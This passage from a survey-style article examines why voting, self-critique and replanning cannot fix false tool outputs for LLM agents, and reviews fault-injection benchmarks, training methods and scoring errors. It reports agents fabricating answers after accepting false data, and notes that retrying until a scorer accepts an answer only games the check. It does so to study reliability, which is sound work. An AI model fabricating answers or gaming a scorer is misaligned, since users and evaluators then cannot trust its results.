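| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 62.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSWE | 5 | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| BrowseComp | 3 | 71.5 | 79.8 |

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, the model achieved about 70% of the possible gain, more than the older models did on search tasks. It did so without an outside judge or further training in judging. This suggests that poor selection is not a fixed limit of models judging their own work, although the scoring method and tasks also differed from those in Li and colleagues' study.

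The gains were much smaller on three versions of SWE-bench, at 1.1 to 2.4 points with three runs each. DeepSWE also tests software repair, and the gain there was 9.9 points, so software repair in general can't be the reason. The report gives no pass@3 for the SWE-bench sets, so it isn't clear whether the model chose badly among its three runs or the runs usually all succeeded or all failed.

If runs tend to fail on the same tasks, more variety among them could help. Zhu and colleagues compared four GPT-4.1 runs with one run each from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mixed group's pass@4 was 74.6%, compared with 69.1% for the four GPT-4.1 runs, even though each of the other models was weaker than GPT-4.1 on its own. An agent would still need a good judge to turn the higher pass@4 into a higher success rate, and the judge would have more bad runs to reject in a mixed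 group.

These gains take a lot of computation. Nemotron needed five complete runs per task, and about 50 more model calls to compare them, to reach 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. In the same report, three other open models scored higher with single runs: DeepSeek V4 Flash (76.8%), GLM-5.3 Flash (82.7%) and Qwen3.8 Flash-Next (85.8%).

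## Why voting and revision cannot correct false or missing observations

A false product page can defeat a plan's assertions and also mislead voters, judges and critics, since they may all read the same page. More reasoning about the page can't reveal the mistake unless the page conflicts with something else the agent has seen or knows.

### What makes an error environment-rooted

We can classify an agent's error by comparing the agent with an ideal reader who has the same observations and background knowledge and makes the best possible use of them. The error is the model's if the ideal reader would have succeeded, and environment-rooted if the ideal reader would have failed too.

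The ideal reader can also ask a question or look something up, so a failure is the model's if the agent had good reason to check something, had a way to check it, and didn't.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make the same distinction for juries, between an ideal vote, which follows the best interpretation of the evidence, and a correct vote, which matches the truth. The two differ if, for example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

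Environment-rooted errors take several forms.

| Form | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Information never shown | A customer doesn't mention that the shoes are for a child | Asking, or looking elsewhere |
| Transient fault | A search times out once | Trying again |
| Persistent false return | A stock system keeps returning yesterday's count | A different source |
| Misleading success signal | A tool confirms a booking that it never saved | Checking the booking itself |
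| Changed rules | A supplier renames a field, so a request that used to work now fails | Reading the new instructions |
| Impossible or wrongly scored task | No product meets the request, or the scorer rejects a right answer | Stopping and reporting it, or repairing the scorer |

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit tool faults, which produce an error message, from implicit ones, which return a response in the right format but with false content. Either kind can be transient or permanent. In the paper's benchmark, ToolMaze, an agent facing a permanent fault should switch to another tool if there is one. If there isn't, the benchmark counts a proper stop as success.

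Misleading success signals often involve a mistake by the model as well. In the airline tasks of Tau², the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of the failures observed there left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. The agent had the policy, so breaking it was the model's error, but the tool's normal response gave the agent no sign that anything was wrong.

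An agent can also infer too much from a success signal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool and then declared a set of timestamps consistent. The tool didn't assess whether the locations involved were plausible, so its result couldn't establish that the timestamps were consistent.

### A misread observation is the model's error

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a shop's agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, but the tool's response contained a different number. The observation was accurate and the agent miscounted, so this is not an environment-rooted error. Another sample or a careful recount could fix it.

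Barke and colleagues labelled the decisive mistake in 170 failed runs from several kinds of task. In 52 of these runs (counts here are converted from percentages), the agent misinterpreted a tool's output. In another 35, the cause was incomplete information about what the user wanted, a request that no tool supported, or a system failure.

These counts don't measure how often the environment causes errors, because some agents with incomplete information could have asked for more. None of the nine categories covers a tool that returns a false value without an error message, so the study also can't show how often that happened.

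The same symptom can have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool calls keep failing. The paper attributes the failure to the agent if it ignores an error message that explains the problem, and to the outside service if the request was valid but the service has changed or is unavailable. A third label covers failures to which both contributed.

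Two people separately labelled the causes of 150 failures from the software site GitHub. Their agreement score was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the cause can usually, but not always, be identified.

### The information argument

Suppose a shop's page shows "in stock" both when a shoe is available and when it has just sold out. An agent that sees only this page cannot tell the two cases apart. Voting on what to do, criticising its plan or simulating the purchase adds no information about the stock, so the agent has no reason to act differently when the shoe has sold out.

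To state this generally, let F be the hidden fact that determines the right action, such as whether the shoe is available. Let C be everything the agent has to go on, meaning its observations and what the model already knows. Let M be whatever the model produces from C, such as ten sampled answers, a critique or a simulated plan. M can depend on F only through C:

F → C → M.

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

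I(F; M) ≤ I(F; C),

where I(F; X) is the mutual information, a measure of how much X reduces uncertainty about F. Processing C can't add information about F.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a statement about decisions. They let P_e(X) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach using only X, and prove that

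P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

Someone who has C can generate M in the same way, apply any decision rule that uses M, and get the same error rate. The best rule for C is therefore at least as good as the best rule for M. This holds even when M is sampled randomly, because the randomness is independent of F.

Tran and Kiela apply this to messages between several copies of a model. They argue that one model with the full context can do at least as well as several copies that pass summaries to each other. The same proof covers votes, critiques and simulated plans, since a model generates all of these from information it already has.

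The theorem limits how good a decision can be, but it doesn't predict how well a real model will do. A model can overlook a fact in a long history, and a critique may then reveal it. Tran and Kiela note that their guarantee no longer applies when a model uses its context badly. A group that reorganises the full context can then do better than a single pass by one model. Computation can make information easier to access without adding to it, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains.

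The limit also applies only while C stays the same. *PACE* (2026) notes that groups of agents can get around it by using outside tools. A judge built on a different model may also add information the agent lacks. The important question about each scheme is therefore whether it adds new information.

| Scheme | Does it bring new observations? |
|---|---|
| Vote on one action | No, all proposals start from the same history |
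| Vote over whole runs | Yes, but often from the same sources |
| Self-Refine without tools | No |
| Reflexion | Yes, a new run and a verdict on the last one |
| Plan simulated by the model | No |
| Search that carries out real actions, such as LATS | Yes |
| ReAct, or replanning during a run | Yes, after each action |

A vote on one action therefore can't correct even a temporary fault in the previous step, such as a false search result that a new search might have corrected.

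### A stock-checking tool that is wrong in 10% of tasks

Suppose an agent has to reserve an item at the one shop in a chain that has it. A stock-checking tool names the shop, but it names the wrong one in 10% of tasks. When the tool is right, the agent makes the right reservation 80% of the time. When the tool is wrong, the agent never does. A single run therefore succeeds

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of the time.

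Suppose the agent prepares the reservation in several runs and makes it only if more than half of them agree. If the tool's mistake persists across runs, every run of a task gets the same answer from the tool. When that answer is right, a majority of five runs is right 94.2% of the time, so the vote succeeds in 0.9 × 94.2%, or about 85%, of all tasks. More runs can raise this toward 90% but not above it.

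If the tool instead makes an independent mistake in 10% of runs, each run has a 72% chance of success. A majority of five is right about 86% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

| Votes | Fault persists across runs (%) | Fresh fault in each run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| 21 | 89.9 | 98.4 |
| Unlimited | 90 | 100 |

With five votes, the two cases are hard to tell apart. If the fault persists, even an unlimited number of votes would raise the success rate only five percentage points above the 85% reached with five. A developer who saw voting raise the rate from 72% to 85% might still reasonably expect more votes to fix the remaining failures.

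The same limit applies to revision and planning. A perfect critic could correct every mistake the agent makes when the tool returns a true answer, which would raise the success rate to 90%. In the other 10% of tasks, the critic would have the wrong shop's name and no reason to doubt it.

The 90% limit is an example of Dietrich and List's main result. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal interpretation of the shared evidence. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being correct then approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If each juror instead had separate, independent evidence, that chance would approach 100%, as it does when faults occur independently in each run. Correlated errors can impose a similar limit on voting, and here the shared false answer causes the correlation.

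Even a unanimous vote may prove little. Suppose a tool reports only whether an item is in stock, is right 90% of the time either way, and one item in five is really in stock. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the item is in stock after a unanimous "yes" approaches

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

A second source can raise the ceiling. Suppose the agent can consult another stock tool that is also wrong in 10% of tasks, independently of the first. Both tools are right in 81% of tasks, only one is right in 18%, and both are wrong in 1%. If the agent could always tell which tool was right when they disagreed, its ceiling would be 99%.

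But if the agent picks a tool at random whenever the tools disagree, it chooses correctly in half of the 18%. It can then be right in at most 81% + 9% = 90% of tasks, the same as with one tool. To benefit from the second tool, the agent needs a way to resolve disagreements, such as phoning the shop. A third independent tool would also help, because at least two of the three would be right in 97.2% of tasks.

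Disagreement between the two tools is useful even if the agent can't resolve it, because the agent can stop and ask a person. When the tools agree, they are right at least 98.8% of the time. But this all depends on the sources being independent, and two websites that read the same stock database will often be wrong at the same time.

### Implausible returns, new evidence and retries

One objection is that a model knows enough about the world to notice some false observations. Zhu and colleagues mention a negative stock count, which can't be true. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that agents adopted unrelated values from false search results less often than plausible ones (12.6% versus 68.0%).

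This is compatible with the argument, because C includes what the model already knows. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of a yes-or-no fact, and a tool that is right 90% of the time returns the opposite answer. The agent's original belief is still 68% likely to be true. An agent that adopts the tool's answer anyway makes a model error, and a critique that reminds it of what it knows could help.

However, a model that detects a false return can't always correct it. For example, it may recognize that a shop can't have minus three pairs of shoes without having the real number. It then needs another source, or it should say that it can't determine the answer. In the experiments in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), rejecting bad evidence similarly helped mainly when the agent could answer well without it.

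A stronger objection is that ReAct and replanning can also gather new observations. An agent that searches again, opens another page or asks the customer changes C, so the limit changes too. For example, the PreFlect agent in the planning section got past a dead website by finding the information in an internet archive. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents recovered much of their lost performance when accurate evidence followed an early false result.

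An agent rechecks an observation only if it sees a reason to. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated 91.3% of explicit tool errors as a problem, compared with 58.8% of plausible wrong values. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces made-up answers to agents accepting false data when they first see it, before any retry. A ReAct agent that has accepted a false result, such as the wrong shop, can go on to collect more evidence about that shop.

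Retries can fix transient faults. If a search times out 10% of the time, independently on each try, three tries in a row will all time out only 0.1% of the time. Repeating a query can also expose a fault that produces no error message, if the false value changes or disappears on a later try. If the fault persists, the results agree, and the agent may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

An agent often can't tell from a single error message which kind of fault caused it. ToolMaze, for example, can return the same "not found" error for transient and permanent faults. A sensible agent would therefore retry a few times, then switch to another source or stop.

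### When thinking is not enough

A model may also lack information it needs even when no tool is faulty. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, September 2026) examined when further thought helps a model and when it needs outside information. The study tested eight small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions.

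The researchers stopped a model partway through a problem and had it continue eight times from the same point. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they called the situation an execution bottleneck, meaning the model could solve the problem but not reliably. If none did, they called it a knowledge bottleneck.

They first looked at about 13,400 places where a model had written a word such as "wait" or "hmm", which often marks a pause to reconsider. They compared continuations that kept the word with others from the same point in which the model couldn't use such words. Reconsidering helped mainly when the model was already able to reach a right answer. Smaller models also reconsidered often but gained less from it.

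The researchers then inserted one of three texts into failed attempts: a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, is that correct?"), a relevant hint that didn't reveal the answer, or a hint for an unrelated problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, unrelated hints helped little, prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more.

A model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three. Lee and colleagues checked 76 points at which the first eight new continuations had failed, and found that 28 had at least one success within 64 continuations. Even at those 28 points, relevant hints helped far more than prompts to reconsider.

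The study doesn't directly test the information argument. A maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that can't find the method isn't missing information in the theorem's sense. Another model had solved each problem before writing the hint, and its maths hints described the key strategy. The study also used no tools or websites that might return false information. Its results show a practical limit in addition to the theoretical one, since reconsidering often fails to supply what a small model lacks.

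Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to ask stronger models short questions when it got stuck. The stronger models couldn't see the original problem and had instructions not to give a final answer. The researchers tested the trained model on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most a quarter of the time before this training.

| Model | At least one success in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|
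| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with further training in reasoning alone | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to search documents | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to ask stronger models | 46.0 |

Some of this gain came from the stronger models' own abilities, so it doesn't measure the value of missing facts alone. But the trained model was also good at choosing when to ask. In a further test on 50 problems, the researchers took the points where the model had chosen to ask and compared asking with continuing to think. Asking raised the model's chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking essentially didn't help.

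## Experiments with faulty tools, noisy feedback and flawed tasks

The original ReAct study gives an early idea of how many failures come from the environment. Yao and colleagues randomly sampled about 50 successful and 50 failed HotpotQA runs for ReAct, and the same number for chain-of-thought, which answers from memory. They sorted the runs by hand.

| Cause of failure (% of failed runs) | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
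|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 47 | 16 |
| The search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Made-up facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| A right answer that didn't match the answer key | 29 | 28 |

Searching eliminated made-up facts, the main problem with chain-of-thought, but made ReAct dependent on the search tool. About half of ReAct's failures involved that tool or the answer key, so more careful reasoning about the same search results would not have prevented them.

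Some searches still failed partly because of the model's queries. The tool returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the model gave the exact title, and otherwise suggested five similar titles, so a better query might have found the fact. Yao and colleagues noticed that a useless result tended to disrupt the model's reasoning, and that the model then struggled to rephrase the search.

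In the sample, the tool usually failed by returning too little information, so the sample can't show how an agent responds to a tool that returns false information. To study that, researchers deliberately break a working environment.

### Does reflection make faults worse?

Gupta's ReliabilityBench tests agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In the runs with faults, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of going wrong. The tool might time out, refuse the call because of a rate limit, return partial or stale data, or change the data's format. A program checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight.

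The agents were ReAct and a version of Reflexion that reflects after a failure and then tries again. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion also needed 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct. Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

The recovery counts are too small to support this. If the two agents were equally good at recovering, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. That calculation treats every fault as independent, but several faults can occur in the same task, so the evidence is even weaker.

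Gupta also reports that faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0. However, Gupta elsewhere gives the same two numbers as the effect of rewording the instructions, which took ReAct from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion from 96.3% to 86.3%. In a separate test with a mix of faults, the agents succeeded in 96.25% of 80 runs, so those faults lowered the success rate by at most 3.75 points.

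Faults might do more damage when the instructions are also reworded, but both drops would be unlikely to match exactly by chance. Most likely, the rewording results were put in the chart about faults by mistake. The difference between the agents is tiny even as a measure of rewording's effect. Out of 80 runs per condition, ReAct failed six more after the rewording and Reflexion failed eight more.

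The comparison is also limited to explicit errors, such as timeouts and rate limits, because Gupta counts only those as faults. An agent that read stale or partial data wasn't counted as having met a fault, even if the data made its run fail. The recovery rates therefore don't measure how well agents recover from plausible false data, where reflection has the least evidence that something is wrong.

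### Error messages cost more than false data

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 24 models including GPT-5.2. The researchers added faults to customer service tasks from Tau², tasks from VitaBench (food delivery, in-store services and travel), and search questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset. A language model altered either the customer's messages or the tools' replies. The researchers adjusted that model's instructions until the faults reduced the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving every task solvable, then used the same instructions to test all the models.

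The faults cut success rates by an average of 20.8% relative to the original rates. The researchers had searched for damaging faults, so this is not an estimate of the effect of everyday faults.

On Tau², the models' average success rate fell from 64% to 42% with faulty tools and to 56% with confusing customers. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a vague customer means but can't work out what is in a database from general knowledge. Tool faults are not always much worse, however. On VitaBench, the two kinds of fault lowered the average from 41% to 32% and 33%.

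The next table breaks down the tool faults by type. In the example, an agent looks up the baggage allowance for a reservation, and the true record shows an economy ticket with one bag. The last two columns are averages over the 16 models with retail results and the 14 with HotpotQA results.

| Tool's reply | Example | Tau² retail (% success) | HotpotQA (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Economy, one bag | 72.0 | 34.9 |
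| Error message | "Service unavailable" | 31.7 | 20.4 |
| Incomplete | One bag, but no ticket class | 38.8 | 32.9 |
| False | First class, three bags | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| Misleading | One bag, with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more | 51.9 | 32.5 |
| Cluttered | Correct, with irrelevant details added | 64.8 | 32.5 |

Error messages did the most harm in both sets of tasks, although they are the easiest fault to notice. An agent that notices an error still has to find a way around it, because it has received none of the reply it needed. A false reply may be wrong only in a field that the task doesn't depend on.

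The success rate also does not measure how much harm a failure causes. An agent that gives up after an error message and one that refunds the wrong order both score zero, but the wrong refund may leave the customer much worse off.

The breakdowns for some of the other tasks appear to contain copying errors. In the airline results, the scores for misleading tool replies are almost identical to those for ambiguous customers. On the second search dataset, GPT-3.5 has exactly the same score as two DeepSeek models in every condition.

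Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability does little to protect a model from faults, though their results are more mixed. They saw reasoning models treat false data as an important clue and build a careful argument around it. But of the seven models tested with reasoning both on and off, five kept a larger share of their success rate with reasoning on when Tau² tools were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. On the search questions, reasoning brought no consistent advantage.

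For most models, a fault in the middle of a run did more damage than one near the start or end. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left near the end. In the middle, it has seen enough to act confidently and is more likely to trust a new observation.

### Why a false value is hard to notice

In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) examined how an agent responds when a faulty tool reply arrives. They replayed 53 Tau² retail tasks up to a point where the agent looks up an order, then showed Qwen3-8B either the true record or one of three altered replies: an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment ID that didn't belong to the customer. The database and all other tools stayed correct.

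To find out whether the model could tell that something was wrong, they measured how much each reply surprised it. For a reply x with |x| tokens, the surprise is

S_k(x) = −(1/|x|) × log P(x | c_k),

where c_0 contains only the description of the tool's format and c_1 also contains everything that has happened so far. The difference,

G(x) = S_1(x) − S_0(x),

shows what the history adds. True records are easier to predict for a model that has read the conversation, so G was negative for all 53 of them. A reply that conflicts with the history should push G up.

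| Altered reply | S_0 rose (wrong for the format) | G rose (conflicts with the history) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 tasks | 45 of 53 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| False payment ID | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

A model can detect an error message just by knowing the format of a normal reply. The false records have the right format, so S_0 rose in only about half of the tasks, as it would by chance. To detect them, the model has to compare the reply with other information.

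The payment ID is the clearest example of this. G rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct ID had appeared earlier in the run. It never rose in the other six, where the agent hadn't yet looked up the customer's profile. The information argument predicts this, because in those six tasks the model had seen nothing that conflicted with the false ID.

The false order status was harder to detect even when the history contained a clue. The customer might have described the order's state in ordinary words, so the model had to infer that the description contradicted the status.

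The replies also changed which step the model was most likely to take next. The researchers calculated the probability of each possible step, either a call to one of 16 tools or a message to the customer. After an error message, the most likely step changed at 28 points in the replayed runs. In 16 of these cases, it changed to a tool that reads data, usually to look up the same order again. After a false status, the most likely step changed 15 times, including nine changes to a tool that modifies the database and none to a tool that reads data.

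The fault Xu and colleagues created affected only one reply, so a second lookup would have returned the true status. But the false status gave the model no cue to retry.

The false payment ID had almost no effect on which tool the model preferred, but this measure covers only the choice of tool, not the details the model passes to it. An agent given the false ID could still choose the right refund tool and send the money to the wrong payment method.

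The study tested only one small model on one type of task. The replay also kept the model on a fixed path, so the study measures what the model was inclined to do, not whether it would have completed the task. But the pattern fits Kraishan's finding that agents question error messages much more often than plausible wrong values.

### Practising with faulty tools

Developers usually train agents in environments where the tools work and the customers communicate clearly. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether training agents with faults makes them more robust. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes the behaviour in its successful runs more likely.

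Their method, NoisyAgent, starts without faults. Once the model's success rate with faults is within five percentage points of its rate without them, the program adds more faults and makes them harder, until up to half of the runs contain them. It scores each run against others in the same condition,

Â = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the runs with faults or the runs without. This way, a mediocre result under difficult conditions doesn't count against the model just because other runs were easier.

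The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on Tau² and VitaBench tasks, with and without the faults from AgentNoiseBench. The table shows averages over six task types.

| Success rate (%) | Qwen3-8B, no faults | Qwen3-8B, faults | Qwen3-32B, no faults | Qwen3-32B, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Trained without faults | 28.6 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 27.5 |
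| Trained with faults | 29.9 | 25.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. Adding faults to the training raised the success rate under faults by another 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. It also slightly improved performance on tasks without faults.

The proportion of training runs that contain faults affects performance. On food delivery tasks with faults, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 21.5% with the gradual schedule. When every training run contained faults, it reached 13.25%, hardly better than with no training (11.75%) and worse than with fault-free training (16.0%).

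Chen and colleagues report the gains by task type but not by fault type, so their results don't show whether the model learned not to rely on false values. Other evidence suggests it mainly learned to complete the task. In one run, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and some tool calls failed or returned corrupted fields. The untrained model found both orders and confirmed the request, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model processed both returns straight away.

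Under faults, the trained model completed 23 retail tasks that the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but failed to take the final step. The trained model also made fewer tool calls per run under faults (11.4 versus 13.9). This suggests that it had not learned to double-check suspicious replies, although it could have dropped many useless calls and added a few useful checks.

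The training faults were also similar to the test faults. Both sets included error messages, incomplete data, misleading data and clutter. Several researchers worked on both projects. This training might help an agent less with faults it hasn't practised on.

### Teaching an agent to recover

Reflexion relies on the agent to explain its own failure. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, argue that this seldom helps when a reply is well-formed but false, because the model that accepted the reply also writes the criticism and has no evidence against it. They therefore collect lessons from many models and train a single agent on those lessons.

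1. They collected 177,700 tool replies from existing tests, of which 24,510 were errors, and sorted the errors into eight types.
2. They built 557 simulated environments and inserted these errors at random. Nine different models attempted the tasks.
3. A model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 short rules for recovering from common mistakes.
4. For each failed run, the program went back to just before the first mistake and let the agent continue with the relevant rule in its prompt. If the agent then succeeded, the researchers used the new run for training, with the rule removed from the prompt.
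5. The agent then practised through reinforcement learning, with faults in some of the runs.

Because of step 4, the trained agent has to recover without being told the rule. The researchers also created training runs in which the agent restarted the whole task, and others in which a simulated user pointed out the mistake.

| Tau² success rate (%) | No faults | Faulty tools | Confusing customers |
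|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with Reflexion | 34.5 | 17.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 72.0 |

Agent-Reflex more than doubled Reflexion's success rate with faulty tools. Most of that lead came from Agent-Reflex being a better agent overall, since it was also far ahead without faults. When the tools were faulty, the original model kept 54% of its normal success rate, compared with 50% with Reflexion, 62% with Agent-Reflex and 75% for GPT-5.2. By this measure, Agent-Reflex made the model more robust, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

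Agent-Reflex averaged 45.9% on Tau² with faults, compared with 37.6% for NoisyAgent, which started from the same model. On VitaBench, Agent-Reflex averaged 12.3% and NoisyAgent 14.2%. The training runs in which the agent repaired a mistake immediately mattered most. Without them, Agent-Reflex's Tau² average fell to 41.3%.

These results don't directly test the argument about false replies. Dong and colleagues point out that Reflexion scored lower than the plain model on VitaBench (6.8% against 11.4%), but those tasks contained no added faults. The faults in the new agent's training also came from replies that reported an error. Learning to recover from a reported error is useful, but it differs from learning to doubt a reply that looks normal.

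### Retrying, cross-checking and stopping

Retrying works well when the fault is temporary and obvious. In Gupta's tests, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when timeouts were the only fault, and in 75 of 80 when rate limits were. Gupta observed that rate-limit errors led agents to abandon the task instead of trying again, though a difference of four runs is weak evidence that rate limits are harder to handle. The program running the agent can easily handle them by waiting and repeating the call without involving the model.

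An agent needs a second source to catch false values, and the payment ID experiment comes closest to testing this. Looking up the customer's profile gave the model a correct ID to compare with the false one. The model then registered the false ID as unexpected, but its next choice of tool hardly changed. A second source may not help an agent that registers a conflict and carries on anyway. A developer could automate the comparison, for instance by having a program block any refund to a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Such a rule works only where the developer knows in advance which records should agree.

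An agent that can't settle a conflict should stop or ask someone, but the fault experiments in this section give it no reason to, because stopping is always a mistake on a task that can be solved. Wang and colleagues kept every task solvable so that they could blame failures on the agent. Chen and colleagues also kept their training tasks solvable, and Dong and colleagues kept only faults from which recovery was possible.

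Using only solvable tasks makes the scores easier to interpret, but it could teach agents to keep going when a tool has permanently failed, because they never earn a reward for stopping. A benchmark such as ToolMaze, which gives credit for stopping when appropriate, could show whether training with faults has this side effect.

### When the task or the scorer is wrong

The scorer is also part of the environment, and its errors can be harder to spot than a tool's because people use it to tell good runs from bad ones. Nearly half of tau-bench's original airline tasks, for example, had errors.

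Impossible tasks in a benchmark make every scheme look less useful. Suppose a fifth of the tasks can't be solved, and a new scheme raises the success rate on the others from 60% to 75%. The benchmark will show a rise from 48% to 60%, a gain of 12 points instead of 15.

Worse, a scorer that rejects right answers can favour one scheme over another. Suppose an agent always answers a question correctly, but writes "United States" in 60% of its runs and "USA" in 40%, and the scorer accepts only "USA".

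| Scheme | Apparent success rate (%) | True success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 40 | 100 |
| Vote over five runs | 32 | 100 |
| Up to seven tries, stopping when the scorer accepts | 97 | 100 |

Voting seems to do harm because it favours the more common wording, which the scorer rejects. If the scorer accepted only "United States", the same vote would seem to help, raising the score from 60% to 68%. An agent that retries until the scorer accepts an answer is only trying different wordings, even though retrying seems to work very well.

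Reflexion's tests on HotpotQA used this kind of retrying, so some of the reported gain may come from agents finding the expected wording. But an agent told that its right answer is wrong may replace it with a wrong one, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the reported gain.

A scorer that is too generous causes the opposite problem. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids, and the scorer checks only that the database hasn't changed. An agent that explains the policy passes, but so does one that gives up after the first error message. With enough tasks like this, a scheme that makes the agent give up more often could appear to improve performance.

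The hand-sorted ReAct failures show how much these errors can affect a real comparison. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain-of-thought scored 29.4%. If 29% of ReAct's failures and 28% of chain-of-thought's were actually correct answers, the true rates would be about 48% and 49%. Both rates would be far higher than the reported scores, but the gap between them would hardly change, because the scoring errors affected both methods about equally.

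The scorer also accepted answers based on made-up facts or reasoning, which Yao and colleagues found behind 14% of chain-of-thought's successful answers and 6% of ReAct's. If we exclude these and assume that the wrongly rejected answers had sound reasoning, ReAct leads by about 47% to 45%. But each sample had only about 50 runs, so these corrected rates could be off by nine or ten points either way, which makes them too imprecise to show which method was better.
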